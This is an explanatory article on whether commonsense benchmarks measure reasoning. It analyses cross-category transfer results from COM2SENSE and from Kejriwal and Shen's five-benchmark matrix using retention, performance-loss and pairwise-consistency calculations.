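# Cross-Scenario Transfer as a Test of What Commonsense Benchmarks Measure

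## The question behind the test, and how transfer is scored

Commonsense reasoning is the ability to infer what people leave unsaid, such as that spilled milk calls for a mop and spilled cereal for a broom, or that someone who has just dropped dinner on the floor will want to clean it up. Researchers measure this ability in AI systems with commonsense benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about everyday life with agreed answers. Benchmark builders usually interpret the score as a measure of a particular kind of reasoning, such as causal or social reasoning. Cross-category transfer is one way to check that interpretation. A researcher trains a model on one category of questions, tests it on another, and measures how much of the accuracy carries over. *Com2Sense* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2021) did this with causal and comparative statements, and called the experiment "cross-scenario"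 because it uses "scenario" to mean a type of reasoning.

### The benchmarks

Most commonsense benchmarks are multiple choice. A typical question is where along a river someone could fill an upright cup on a sunny day, with five possible answers: waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. A person picks "waterfall" because water comes from above there and a sunny day rules out rain. The question comes from *CommonsenseQA* by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), who paid online workers to write 12,247 questions around concepts linked in ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts.

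Five more benchmarks recur in the research on transfer:

- HellaSwag, from Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), gives the opening of a video caption or how-to article and four possible continuations, three of them machine-written.
- PIQA, from Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), gives a practical goal, such as making an outdoor pillow, and two ways to reach it (blow into a trash bag, or into a tin can).
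- Social IQA, from Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), describes a social situation and offers three answers to a question about someone's motives, feelings or next move.
- WinoGrande, from Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), leaves a blank in a sentence about two people or two things, and the model must decide which of them belongs there.
- aNLI, from *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* by Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), gives two observations and two stories about what happened in between. The model picks the likelier one.

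| Benchmark | Answers per question | Accuracy from guessing | Human accuracy | Best model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 88.9% | 55.9% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% |
| Social IQA | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% | 64.5% |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 94.9% | 77.1% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% |
| aNLI | 2 | 50% | 91.4% | 68.9% |

Later systems soon beat the model scores in the last column. *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* (Kejriwal and Shen, 2020) reports that by late August 2020 the leading systems had reached 93.9% on HellaSwag and 83.2% on Social IQA, both within two points of human scores. On WinoGrande, *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 when given only a few worked examples. High scores are therefore well established, but what they are evidence of remains an open question.

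### Fine-tuning

Most of the early scores came from fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on examples of a particular task. The language models that appear most often in this work are BERT, from Google, and RoBERTa, Facebook's more heavily trained version of it. Both first learned from large amounts of ordinary text. To adapt them to PIQA, Bisk and colleagues fed in the goal with each solution separately, added a small layer that converts the model's internal state into a number for each solution, and turned the two numbers into probabilities. They then trained the model on about 16,000 questions to give the correct solution the higher probability.

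That procedure doesn't constrain how the model reaches the answer. Any feature of the text that separates right solutions from wrong ones will reduce the training error, even if it has nothing to do with pillows.

### What the score is supposed to measure

Social scientists call an ability that can't be measured directly, such as causal reasoning, a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe it as how far a score supports claims about the phenomenon the benchmark targets. Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence on construct validity.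 They also warn that commonsense tasks make it hard to tell reasoning apart from what a model already knows.

Given that warning, reasoning types should be kept separate from knowledge domains. A reasoning type is a kind of inference that is supposed to be the same whatever the subject matter, and a knowledge domain is the subject matter itself. Singh and colleagues label every statement in their benchmark, COM2SENSE, by both. The domains are physical, social and temporal. The reasoning types, which they call scenarios, are causal (judging whether a cause or a consequence is right) and comparative (judging which of two or more possibilities is most plausible). For example, the statement that one should turn on the lights to read at night is physical and causal, while the statement that a mop is better than a broom for spilled milk is physical and comparative. A social and comparative example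 is the statement that people will forgive Tim, who ran a red light, more readily than Sam, who robbed a store. The last two statements have no subject matter in common, but if comparative reasoning is a single skill, the same skill should work for both.

The boundaries between other benchmarks are less clear. PIQA and Social IQA are named for domains, whereas aNLI is named for a type of inference, abduction, which means reasoning to the most plausible explanation. Training on PIQA and testing on Social IQA changes the domain. It may also change the reasoning type, but the two datasets have no common set of labels that would show whether it does.

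### Why held-out questions are not enough

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold some questions back from training and score the model on those. This catches a model that has only memorised its training questions, but it does little to catch one that has learned patterns specific to the dataset, because the held-out questions share those patterns. They come from the same source material, often from the same writers, and the same process produced their wrong answers.

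A rule that exploits such a habit is called a shortcut. It gives right answers on a dataset through an incidental pattern and fails where the pattern is absent. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Sakaguchi and colleagues give an example from their first draft of WinoGrande. A monkey loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them exciting or, in the twin sentence, dull. The model must decide whether "them" means the balls or the blocks. It can answer both versions correctly by matching the pleasant word to what the monkey loved and the unpleasant word to what he ignored, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. Sakaguchi and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove questions of this kind,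 but the filter only finds patterns that the model behind it can detect.

Question writers also leave patterns that a model can learn. Of the 122 people who wrote questions for CommonsenseQA, ten wrote more than 85% of them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, fine-tuned BERT to guess who had written a question. It recognised the five most productive writers well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.76 and 0.91. They then split the dataset again so that no writer appeared in both the training and the test questions. Among groups of less productive writers, accuracy fell by almost 10 points for one group and rose by more than 6 for another, compared with a random split, and it varied widely between runs. A follow-up test gave more convincing evidence. When they moved a small share of a prolific writer's questions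 into the training set, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had needed exposure to how that person writes rather than easier questions.

The best-known warning comes from SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag. BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG's held-out questions, close to human level. To find out how, Zellers and colleagues deleted the opening of each story, leaving only the four endings, and retrained the model. It still scored 74.8%, against 25% for guessing. They also tested a SWAG-trained BERT on HellaSwag, where it scored 34.6%. They had built HellaSwag specifically to defeat BERT, and even a BERT trained on it reached only 46.7%, so the drop may not be entirely due to poor transfer. Still, the model's high score on SWAG was a poor predictor of its performance on a closely related task.

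### The logic of the test

Transfer testing gives a model new questions that need the same type of reasoning as its training questions but should not share their patterns. A model that learned the reasoning should be able to use it on the new questions, while one that learned only the patterns should lose most of its advantage. Kejriwal and Shen start from the premise that if several benchmarks all test common sense, a model that has generalised should not do much worse when moved from one to another. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) apply the same logic to comparisons across models, and expect a benchmark that captures reusable reasoning to predict success on other tasks that need it.

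The argument is clearest when the two categories share a reasoning type and differ in everything else, but real experiments rarely meet that condition. If a researcher trains a model on causal statements and tests it on comparative ones, poor transfer might mean that the model used shortcuts or that the two types of reasoning are different skills. People disagree about which interpretation to prefer.

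Good transfer can also mislead, because two datasets may share the same flaws. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that training on WinoGrande helped a model achieve record scores on five related benchmarks, but they cautioned that the gains might also reflect how widespread spurious patterns are in such datasets.

### The transfer matrix

Researchers usually present the results as a transfer matrix, a table of accuracies with training categories as rows and test categories as columns. The diagonal cells hold in-category accuracies, where a model is trained and tested on different questions from the same category. All other cells hold cross-category accuracies.

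The format is older than the commonsense benchmarks. Torralba and Efros (2011) used it for image recognition in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, where they trained systems to find cars and people in one of six photo collections and tested them on all six. Their summary score, "percent drop", keeps the trained system fixed while the test set changes, so differences in test-set difficulty affect the score. One person classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection, had a drop of minus 63%. It appeared to perform better on the other collections than on its own, largely because two of them were much easier.

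Comparing down a column avoids that problem because the test questions stay the same and only the training changes, so an easy or hard test set affects both accuracies. Kejriwal and Shen define their score this way, and the three scores below are defined the same way.

### Three scores for one result

Write $A_{in}$ for the in-category accuracy, $A_{cross}$ for the cross-category accuracy on the same test questions, and $c$ for chance, the accuracy that guessing would give. The simplest score is the raw drop, in percentage points:

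$$\text{raw drop} = A_{in} - A_{cross}$$

Performance loss, the score that Kejriwal and Shen use, divides the drop by the in-category accuracy:

$$\text{performance loss} = \frac{A_{in} - A_{cross}}{A_{in}}$$

Retention is the share of the in-category gain over chance that survives when the model was trained on another category:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{A_{cross} - c}{A_{in} - c}$$

In an invented example, a model trained on comparative questions gets 80% of new comparative questions right, and a copy trained on causal questions gets 65% of the same comparative questions right. Each question has two possible answers, so chance is 50%. The raw drop is 15 points, and the performance loss is 15/80, or about 19%. Retention is 15/30, or 50%. Both percentages are arithmetically correct, but a 19% loss sounds mild, while 50% retention shows that the model lost half of its accuracy above chance.

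If the questions had five answers instead of two, with the same accuracies, the raw drop and the performance loss would stay the same. Retention would rise to 45/60, or 75%, because 65% is a much better result when guessing gets only 20%. Using performance loss as the score also limits how bad a failure can look. If the model in the two-answer case forgot everything and guessed, its accuracy would fall to about 50%, a performance loss of 37.5%. With five answers, the same failure would give a loss of 75%.

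This matters as soon as a matrix mixes benchmarks with different numbers of answers, as the one in Kejriwal and Shen does. Two of its cells, with retention worked out from the published accuracies, make the point:

| Trained on | Tested on | Chance | In-category | Cross-category | Raw drop | Performance loss | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | aNLI | 50% | 81.9% | 68.1% | 13.8 points | 17% | 57% |
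| aNLI | HellaSwag | 25% | 83.5% | 61.1% | 22.4 points | 27% | 62% |

The move from aNLI to HellaSwag looks clearly worse when measured by performance loss. Once chance is subtracted, the two moves are about level, with the aNLI-trained model slightly ahead. Kejriwal and Shen concluded that the number of answer choices could not fully explain their pattern of losses, since losses were mostly higher on Social IQA, with three choices, than on HellaSwag, with four. That seems right, but it does not make losses on a two-choice test comparable with losses on a five-choice one.

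Retention becomes unstable when in-category accuracy is close to chance. At 56% on two-answer questions, a single point of cross-category accuracy shifts retention by about 17 points. This is a practical worry because fine-tuning is noisy. Bisk and colleagues found that some training settings left a model, BERT especially, at around chance on the task it was training for. Retention also counts anything the model knew beforehand as transfer from the training category. If the model in the invented case could already answer 60% of the comparative questions before any fine-tuning, its retention would start at 33% before it had learned anything from the causal ones. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning is therefore worth reporting next to the matrix.

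## Training on causal statements and testing on comparative ones

Singh and colleagues trained a language model on the causal statements in COM2SENSE and tested it on the comparative ones, then did the reverse. Both times, the model did worse than one trained on the same category it was tested on. How much worse depends heavily on which of the benchmark's two ways of counting correct answers is used, and the gap between the two results bears on why the model failed.

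### The design of COM2SENSE

COM2SENSE contains about 4,000 pairs of statements. In each pair, one statement is true and the other is false, and they differ by only a few words. The statement that one should turn on the lights to read at night becomes false if "on" is changed to "off", and the statement that a mop is better than a broom for spilled milk becomes false if "mop" and "broom" are swapped. A model reads one statement at a time and answers true or false.

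Pairing each true statement with a false one that contains nearly all its words helps guard against shortcuts. A model that reacts only to the topic will usually give both statements the same answer and get one of them wrong.

Each statement has labels for its knowledge domain, its scenario (causal or comparative), and whether it requires reasoning about numbers (numeracy).

Singh and colleagues had online workers write the statements with a language model in the loop, and gave them an incentive to write statements that the model got wrong. This makes a benchmark harder, but it also ties the difficulty to the weaknesses of the models of that time. A model closely related to the one in the loop may score low partly because the statements were written to fool that model.

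The training split has only 804 pairs. The development set, which researchers use to tune and compare models, has 391, and the test set has roughly 2,800.

Standard accuracy is the share of single statements that a model judges correctly, and guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it judges both statements correctly. People score about 95% on both measures. The best model in the original paper, a question-answering system called UnifiedQA-3B, reached 71.3% standard accuracy but only 51.3% pairwise accuracy.

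### The transfer results

For the transfer test Singh and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a successor to BERT from Microsoft. Trained on the full mix of statements, it scored 63.5% standard and 45.3% pairwise. Training it on one scenario at a time gave these results:

| Trained on | Causal test, standard | Causal test, pairwise | Comparative test, standard | Comparative test, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
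| Causal | 63.64% | 35.46% | 59.36% | 28.25% |
| Comparative | 58.47% | 26.43% | 64.50% | 43.86% |

Singh and colleagues call this poor generalization and see it as support for the benchmark's separate reasoning types, but a model that had learned shortcuts might produce the same results.

Each model outperforms the other on the category it was trained on. This is evidence against the comparative training set being larger or cleaner, or that training run having gone unusually well, as the explanation, because the model would then probably have done better on both tests.

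The size of the loss is harder to determine. The last two columns below were calculated by applying the formulas for performance loss and retention to the paper's accuracies, with chance at 50% for single statements and 25% for pairs. The paper does not report these values itself.

| Tested on | Measure | In-category | Cross-category | Performance loss | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Standard | 64.50% | 59.36% | 8% | 65% |
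| Causal | Standard | 63.64% | 58.47% | 8% | 62% |
| Comparative | Pairwise | 43.86% | 28.25% | 36% | 17% |
| Causal | Pairwise | 35.46% | 26.43% | 25% | 14% |

When models trained on causal statements are tested on comparative ones, they keep nearly two-thirds of their gain over guessing by standard accuracy, but about a sixth by pairwise accuracy. Both figures come from the same models answering the same statements, so at least one must be misleading as a measure of how much reasoning carried over.

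### Whether 25% is the right floor for pairs

The 25% comes from imagining a model that flips a fair coin for every statement. It gets each statement right half the time, and both right a quarter of the time. Few models that know nothing would behave so neatly. Suppose a model calls any statement true with probability $q$, whatever the statement is about. It gets a pair right when it says "true" to the true statement and "false" to the false one, so its expected pairwise accuracy is

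$$q(1-q)$$

This reaches 25% only when $q$ is one half. A model that says "true" 80% of the time would score 16%, and one that always says "true" would score 0%. All of these models have a standard accuracy of 50%. Real models also fall below the supposed floor. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 12.91% pairwise.

Using 0 as the floor instead would raise retention from 17% to 64% on comparative pairs and from 14% to 75% on causal pairs. But 0 is no better justified than 25%, and a model can also score above 25% by luck. If its verdicts depended on an irrelevant detail that always differed between the two statements, it would give opposite verdicts on every pair and get half of the pairs right.

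The appropriate floor therefore depends on how often a model gives both statements the same verdict. The two accuracies determine this frequency, so the raw predictions aren't needed.

### Counting the pairs that get the same verdict twice

Only three things can happen to a pair. The model can get both statements right, get both wrong, or give the same verdict twice, in which case it is right about exactly one of them. Write $a$ for standard accuracy, $p$ for pairwise accuracy and $s$ for the share of pairs that get the same verdict twice. Pairs of the last kind contribute half their statements to standard accuracy, so

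$$a = p + \frac{s}{2} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad s = 2(a - p)$$

On the remaining pairs the two verdicts differ, and the model is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Its success rate on those pairs is

$$\frac{p}{1-s}$$

Applied to the published accuracies, the formulas give the following (some rows miss 100% by a point because of rounding):

| Tested on | Trained on | Same verdict twice | Both right | Both wrong | Right when verdicts differ |
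|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Comparative | 41% | 44% | 15% | 75% |
| Comparative | Causal | 62% | 28% | 10% | 75% |
| Causal | Causal | 56% | 35% | 8% | 81% |
| Causal | Comparative | 64% | 26% | 9% | 74% |

Causal training made the model give differing verdicts on comparative pairs much less often, but those verdicts were no less reliable. On causal pairs, differing verdicts became both less frequent and less reliable, with their success rate falling from 81% to 74%.

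The same algebra deals with the floor. A model that gives differing verdicts on a share $1-s$ of the pairs, and picks the direction at random, will get half of those pairs right. Subtracting that from pairwise accuracy leaves

$$p - \frac{1-s}{2} = a - \frac{1}{2}$$

which is just the standard accuracy's gain over guessing. With a floor that reflects the model's own habits, then, pairwise retention is identical to standard retention, at 62% to 65%. The only thing pairwise accuracy adds to standard accuracy is the same-verdict share.

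The pairwise losses came from the fall in standard accuracy and from extra pairs in which the model gave both statements the same verdict. On comparative pairs, the loss was 15.6 points, of which 5.1 came from the fall in accuracy and 10.5, about two-thirds, from the extra same-verdict pairs. On causal pairs, the loss was 9.0 points, of which 5.2 came from the fall in accuracy and 3.9 from the extra same-verdict pairs (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding).

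### A cutoff in the wrong place

One possible reason for the repetition has little to do with reasoning. A classifier such as DeBERTa gives each statement a score, for instance a probability of being true, and answers "true" when the score is above a fixed cutoff, usually 0.5. Let $z_T$ be the score of the true statement, $z_F$ the score of its false twin and $t$ the cutoff. The model gets the pair right only if

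$$z_T > t > z_F$$

To get a pair right, a model has to score the true statement above the cutoff for answering "true" and the false statement below it. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to the claim that a mop is better than a broom for spilled milk, and 0.7 to the claim that a broom is better. It ranks the two claims correctly, but if the cutoff is below 0.7, it answers "true" to both and fails the pair.

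Fine-tuning adjusts the scores so that the cutoff suits the training statements. Statements from another category may score higher or lower overall, perhaps only because people word them differently, and then both statements in a pair fall on the same side of the cutoff more often. The model would still score the more plausible statement higher, but the cutoff would no longer reliably separate true statements from false ones. The comparative results fit this explanation, but the causal results fit it less well because the model also became less reliable there when it gave the two statements different verdicts.

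The figures can't confirm the explanation, though, because the success rates refer to different pairs. After comparative training the model gave differing verdicts on 59% of comparative pairs, and after causal training on only 38%. If those 38% were the easy ones, an unchanged success rate of 75% would hide a real loss of ability. How the model ranked the statements in all the other pairs is unknown, and a good deal hangs on it:

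- If it ranked same-verdict pairs as well as it ranked the others, after both kinds of training, then its ability to rank comparative statements transferred in full.
- If it ranked them no better than a coin flip after both kinds of training, retention is the 65% already given by standard accuracy.
- If only the comparative-trained model had a good ranking hidden in its same-verdict pairs, retention drops to about 38%.

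The model may also repeat its verdict because it relies less on the few words that differ between the two statements and more on their shared topic, which would push their scores closer together. The pairing is meant to expose this kind of failure. A misplaced cutoff should make most of the repeated verdicts "true" or most of them "false", while judging by topic should produce plenty of both. Standard and pairwise accuracy don't distinguish between these cases. Counting the "true" answers in each cell of the matrix would help, and measuring the share of pairs in which the true statement gets the higher score would be better.

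Models can lean strongly towards "true" on COM2SENSE statements. Bian, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Rule or Story, Which is a Better Commonsense Expression*, tested Vicuna, a small open chat model, on the 782 development statements. It scored 52.3%, barely above chance, and 90.2% of its errors were "yes" to a false statement. Together those figures imply that Vicuna said "yes" to about 85% of the false statements and about 91% of the true ones. Bian and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of negative common sense in ordinary text, since people rarely write that a stapler is not for sewing. The result is weak support for the cutoff explanation, because they prompted Vicuna rather than training it on one category and testing it on another, and because nothing suggests that its underlying ranking of the statements was good.

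### Choosing between two statements, and training without twins

Two other experiments in the COM2SENSE paper bear on the question, although neither involves a change of category.

In one, DeBERTa-large had to choose the true statement in a pair, which removes the need for a cutoff. It was right 70.63% of the time, compared with a standard accuracy of 63.53% when it judged each statement separately. The two numbers can fairly be compared because a model that chose using its separate verdicts, and guessed at random when they matched, would on average score its standard accuracy. The extra 7 points must therefore come from information missing from the separate verdicts.

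The decomposition suggests where that information was. When judging statements singly, the model gave both statements the same verdict in 36% of pairs and was right on 71% of the rest. If its choices on the rest stayed the same, it must have chosen correctly on about 69% of the same-verdict pairs to reach 70.63% overall, nearly as often as on the others. One would expect this if the model had already ranked most of the same-verdict pairs correctly, but with both statements on the same side of the cutoff.

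Some of the gain may come from the change of task instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vera*, suggest that a model does better when it can compare all the options directly. Their model scores statements one at a time and answers multiple-choice questions by picking the highest-scoring statement, which requires no cutoff. A second model, trained on the same multiple-choice data but able to see every option at once, beat it by only 1.5 points on average. If seeing both statements helped DeBERTa by a similar amount, most of the 7 points would be due to the missing cutoff. This comparison is loose, since it involves different models and an average over many benchmarks.

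Liu and colleagues also found that their model's default cutoff was generally close to the best one, and they saw no need to adjust it for each benchmark. This counts against the cutoff explanation, but they had trained their model on millions of statements, including about 400,000 from question-answering datasets. DeBERTa had to learn its cutoff from some fraction of 804 pairs, all from a single scenario.

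The other COM2SENSE experiment compared training on both members of each pair with training on only one. Pairwise accuracy was 40.49% with both members and 19.00% with one. Under the same decomposition, removing the twins raised the share of pairs given the same verdict from 46% to 75%, while the success rate on pairs given differing verdicts rose only from 75% to 76%.

This is the same pattern as the comparative transfer result but more extreme, although here the type of reasoning stayed the same. So even a large drop in pairwise accuracy isn't enough to show that a model lacks the type of reasoning in the test.

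Twins probably help because they show the model which words matter. If the same sentence about spilled milk appears once as true and once as false, the milk can't determine the answer. A model trained on causal pairs has been shown this only for causal statements, and may rely on the topic when tested on comparative ones. This favours the rival explanation, whereas the choice experiment favours the cutoff. Both explanations could be right, since a model can rely on the topic and also have its cutoff in the wrong place.

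### Weaknesses of the experiment

The test covers only DeBERTa-large, and Singh and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across training runs. This is a serious gap because, with so little training data, the order of the examples and the random starting values of the new layer can affect the results considerably.

A separate experiment that varied the amount of training data hints at how much the scores might move. With 20% of the data used for training, about the same share as in the official split, DeBERTa-large scored 41.51% pairwise, compared with 45.30% in the main results. Google's T5 scored 34.29%, compared with 41.84%. The test sets were different, so this isn't a clean measure of noise. Still, differences of 4 to 8 points between nearly identical experiments make the 9-point pairwise loss on causal statements look less secure than the 16-point loss on comparative ones.

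The paper doesn't state how many pairs were in each partition. The unknown test sizes are probably less of a concern than the unknown training sizes. Even with only 400 pairs in a category, the standard error of a pairwise accuracy would be about 2.5 points, small enough for both losses to be clear. But a model trained on one scenario learns from only part of the 804 pairs, and retention is unstable when the in-category model is weak. The in-category models are only about 14 points above chance in standard accuracy, so a one-point change in cross-category accuracy shifts retention by about 7 points.

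The two scenarios also differ in content. About 43% of the causal statements involve numeracy, compared with 35% of the comparative ones. Both models are tested on the same statements, so this difference can't make one model's test harder than the other's. It can affect what the models learned, since causal training includes more examples involving numbers. The eight-point difference seems too small to explain much of the loss, but it means the scenario was not the only thing that changed.

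COM2SENSE does not include the most useful test, which would train a model on physical comparative statements and test it on social comparative ones. The dataset makes this possible because it labels every statement by both domain and scenario. The reasoning type would stay fixed while the subject matter changed, so a failure would be much harder to attribute to a difference between two reasoning skills. A matching test from physical comparative to physical causal statements would show the effect of changing only the scenario. Comparing the two results would show whether scenario matters more than subject matter, which the claim about separate reasoning types depends on. The practical obstacle is the small amount of labelled data. The answers to the test statements are not public, so outside researchers have only 1,195 labelled pairs across six combinations of domain and scenario, or about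 200 for each if they are evenly spread.

### Later scores on COM2SENSE

Later work has mostly used COM2SENSE as an undivided benchmark. One of these studies, *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), is relevant to the same-verdict problem. The researchers noticed that OpenAI's GPT-3 often gave the same answer to a statement and its negation, and designed a prompting method to make it more consistent.

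The model first writes reasons why a statement might be true and reasons why it might be false. It then judges whether each reason is true and whether its negation is true. If the two answers are opposite, the method keeps the reason as consistent. If not, the model writes further reasons for and against that reason, and the method drops any branch that never reaches a consistent one. Finally, a standard logic solver finds the set of true and false labels that best fits the model's judgments and the logical relations between the reasons, and this set determines the answer for the original statement.

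This gave 75.0% standard and 68.7% pairwise accuracy on the COM2SENSE test set, with no fine-tuning of GPT-3 on the benchmark. The table compares this result with those of the fine-tuned models from the original paper. The last two columns are again calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Standard | Pairwise | Same verdict twice | Right when verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 59.4% | 33.3% | 52% | 70% |
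| T5-large | 60.6% | 41.8% | 38% | 67% |
| DeBERTa-large | 63.5% | 45.3% | 36% | 71% |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 71.3% | 51.3% | 40% | 86% |
| GPT-3 with maieutic prompting | 75.0% | 68.7% | 13% | 79% |

GPT-3 leads UnifiedQA-3B by less than 4 points in standard accuracy but by more than 17 in pairwise accuracy. Nearly 14 of those 17 points arise because GPT-3 less often gives both statements in a pair the same verdict. When a model gave the two statements different verdicts, UnifiedQA-3B was right more often than GPT-3. A method that enforces consistency can therefore raise pairwise accuracy a lot without improving a model's ability to tell true statements from false ones by as much. It would be interesting to test how the method, or even a simple adjustment of the cutoff, affects the cross-scenario results.

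Scores rose quickly after that. Liu and colleagues recast COM2SENSE as a choice of the true statement from each of the 391 development pairs. ChatGPT scored 76.7% and GPT-4 94.0%, the latter apparently on a sample of about 100 pairs. Their own model reached 85.9%, but its training data included COM2SENSE. ChatGPT and GPT-4 judged each statement separately rather than choosing between the two, and Liu and colleagues broke ties at random, so these two models' scores amount to standard accuracy. A standard accuracy of 94% implies a pairwise accuracy between 88% and 94%, not far below the human 95%.

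The wording of the prompt and the version of the model also affect scores. Bian and colleagues got 70.5% from ChatGPT on the same development statements, 6 points less than Liu and colleagues did. That gap is larger than the 5 points of standard accuracy that DeBERTa lost when the category changed. The later scores in *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) aren't comparable at all, because *BIRD* rebuilt COM2SENSE into 3,822 new items covering 216 situations to test how well models estimate probabilities.

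No one appears to have published a repeat of the cross-scenario test with a newer model. Running it again on a model as strong as GPT-4 would not be very informative, because a model that gets 94% of the statements right before fine-tuning can gain at most 6 points from training on either scenario. Its retention would be close to 100% whether or not anything had transferred. A useful repeat would need either harder statements with the same labels or a model weak enough to learn something from the training pairs.

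## Training on one commonsense benchmark and testing on another

A year before COM2SENSE, Kejriwal and Shen tested transfer between whole benchmarks. They took a publicly available ensemble of RoBERTa models, fine-tuned a copy on each of five commonsense benchmarks, and tested every copy on all five. On each benchmark, the copy trained on it did better than the other four, often by a wide margin, and Kejriwal and Shen concluded that fine-tuned commonsense models do not generalize well. Yet other researchers had already used commonsense benchmarks, including one of these five, as extra training for other tests, with good results. Some arithmetic shows that the two findings are compatible.

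### Five benchmarks and twenty-five accuracies

The five benchmarks are aNLI, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQA and CycIC (the Cyc Intelligence Challenge). CycIC is a set of general questions that sometimes need a little logic. One question is what immediately follows 2 p.m., with the choices December, January, November, Wednesday and 3 p.m.

| Benchmark | What the model reads | Options | Training questions | Test questions |
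|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | Two observations | 2 | 169,654 | 1,532 |
| HellaSwag | The opening of a scene | 4 | 39,905 | 10,042 |
| PIQA | A practical goal | 2 | 16,113 | 1,838 |
| Social IQA | A situation and a question | 3 | 33,410 | 1,954 |
| CycIC | A question | 5 | 6,570 | 947 |

Kejriwal and Shen tested on the development sets, since the answers to the official test sets are not public. They changed the layout of the questions where a model needed it, but left the content alone. The full transfer matrix, in percent correct, is:

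| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| HellaSwag | 68.1 | 83.5 | 69.9 | 51.5 | 35.1 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 56.4 | 75.6 | 51.0 | 37.1 |
| Social IQA | 68.8 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 50.8 |
| CycIC | 62.8 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 81.1 |

They ran two sets of significance tests. The first compared, within each column, each cross-trained model with the one trained for those questions. All twenty differences were significant at the 99% level, so chance in the choice of test questions can't explain them. This kind of test doesn't account for chance variation between training runs.

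The second set of comparisons was along the rows, between a model's accuracy on the benchmark it was trained on and its accuracy on the others. Most of these differences were also significant, but Kejriwal and Shen report no significant difference between the HellaSwag-trained model's results on HellaSwag and aNLI. That is hard to reconcile with their accuracies of 83.5% on 10,042 questions and 68.1% on 1,532, which are about 12 standard errors apart. The discrepancy matters little, because comparisons along a row reflect differences in difficulty as well as transfer.

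Kejriwal and Shen had expected the largest losses on the narrow benchmarks, PIQA and Social IQA, and smaller losses when the training set was broad, as they considered aNLI, HellaSwag and CycIC to be. But PIQA had the smallest losses, between 7% and 17%, while Social IQA's ran from 31% to 36%. Training on HellaSwag was no better than training on PIQA. It led to losses of 17% on aNLI, 33% on Social IQA and 57% on CycIC, compared with 17%, 34% and 54% after training on PIQA. CycIC, which they had also considered broad, was the worst benchmark to train on and the hardest to transfer to. Kejriwal and Shen inferred that a change of subject matter couldn't fully explain the losses. They also rejected differences in difficulty and in the number of options, and considered dataset bias the most plausible explanation.

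### The matrix recomputed as retention

Performance loss ignores chance, which in this matrix ranges from 20% to 50%. Recomputed from the published accuracies as retention, the matrix looks like this:

| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | – | 62% | 79% | 45% | 40% |
| HellaSwag | 57% | – | 78% | 42% | 25% |
| PIQA | 56% | 54% | – | 41% | 28% |
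| Social IQA | 59% | 61% | 73% | – | 50% |
| CycIC | 40% | 41% | 50% | 37% | – |
| *Average retention* | 53% | 54% | 70% | 41% | 36% |
| *Average performance loss* | 18% | 32% | 10% | 33% | 48% |

PIQA and CycIC stay at the two ends of the ranking, but the middle changes. HellaSwag and Social IQA are equally hard to transfer to by performance loss, but retention is 13 points better for HellaSwag, which puts it level with aNLI. The earlier reversal between HellaSwag and aNLI is therefore part of a wider pattern. The two measures also differ for transfer between Social IQA and CycIC. The performance loss is 36% or 37% in either direction, but a model trained on Social IQA retains half of the gain on CycIC, while a model trained on CycIC retains only 37% on Social IQA.

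CycIC may have done poorly as a training set simply because it is small. It has 6,570 training questions, and aNLI has 26 times as many. Kejriwal and Shen thought 6,000 questions were enough to make lack of data an unlikely explanation, but Sap and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on Social IQA only began to level off after about 20,000. On the other hand, PIQA has less than half as many training questions as HellaSwag and was about as useful.

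### What RoBERTa could do before training

Retention counts anything the model already knew as if it came from the training category, and Kejriwal and Shen didn't report how RoBERTa did without fine-tuning. *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (2020) gives a rough estimate for three of the benchmarks by testing RoBERTa-large without any further training. The researchers put each option into the text, measured how well the model could predict the words, and took the most predictable option as its answer.

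| Tested on | Chance | No training | Trained on another benchmark | Trained on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 50% | 65.5% | 62.8% to 68.8% | 81.9% |
| PIQA | 50% | 67.6% | 62.8% to 70.2% | 75.6% |
| Social IQA | 33.3% | 47.3% | 49.3% to 53.1% | 76.9% |

Training on another benchmark added at most 3.3 points on aNLI, 2.6 on PIQA and 5.8 on Social IQA. Models trained on CycIC did worse on aNLI and PIQA than RoBERTa with no training.

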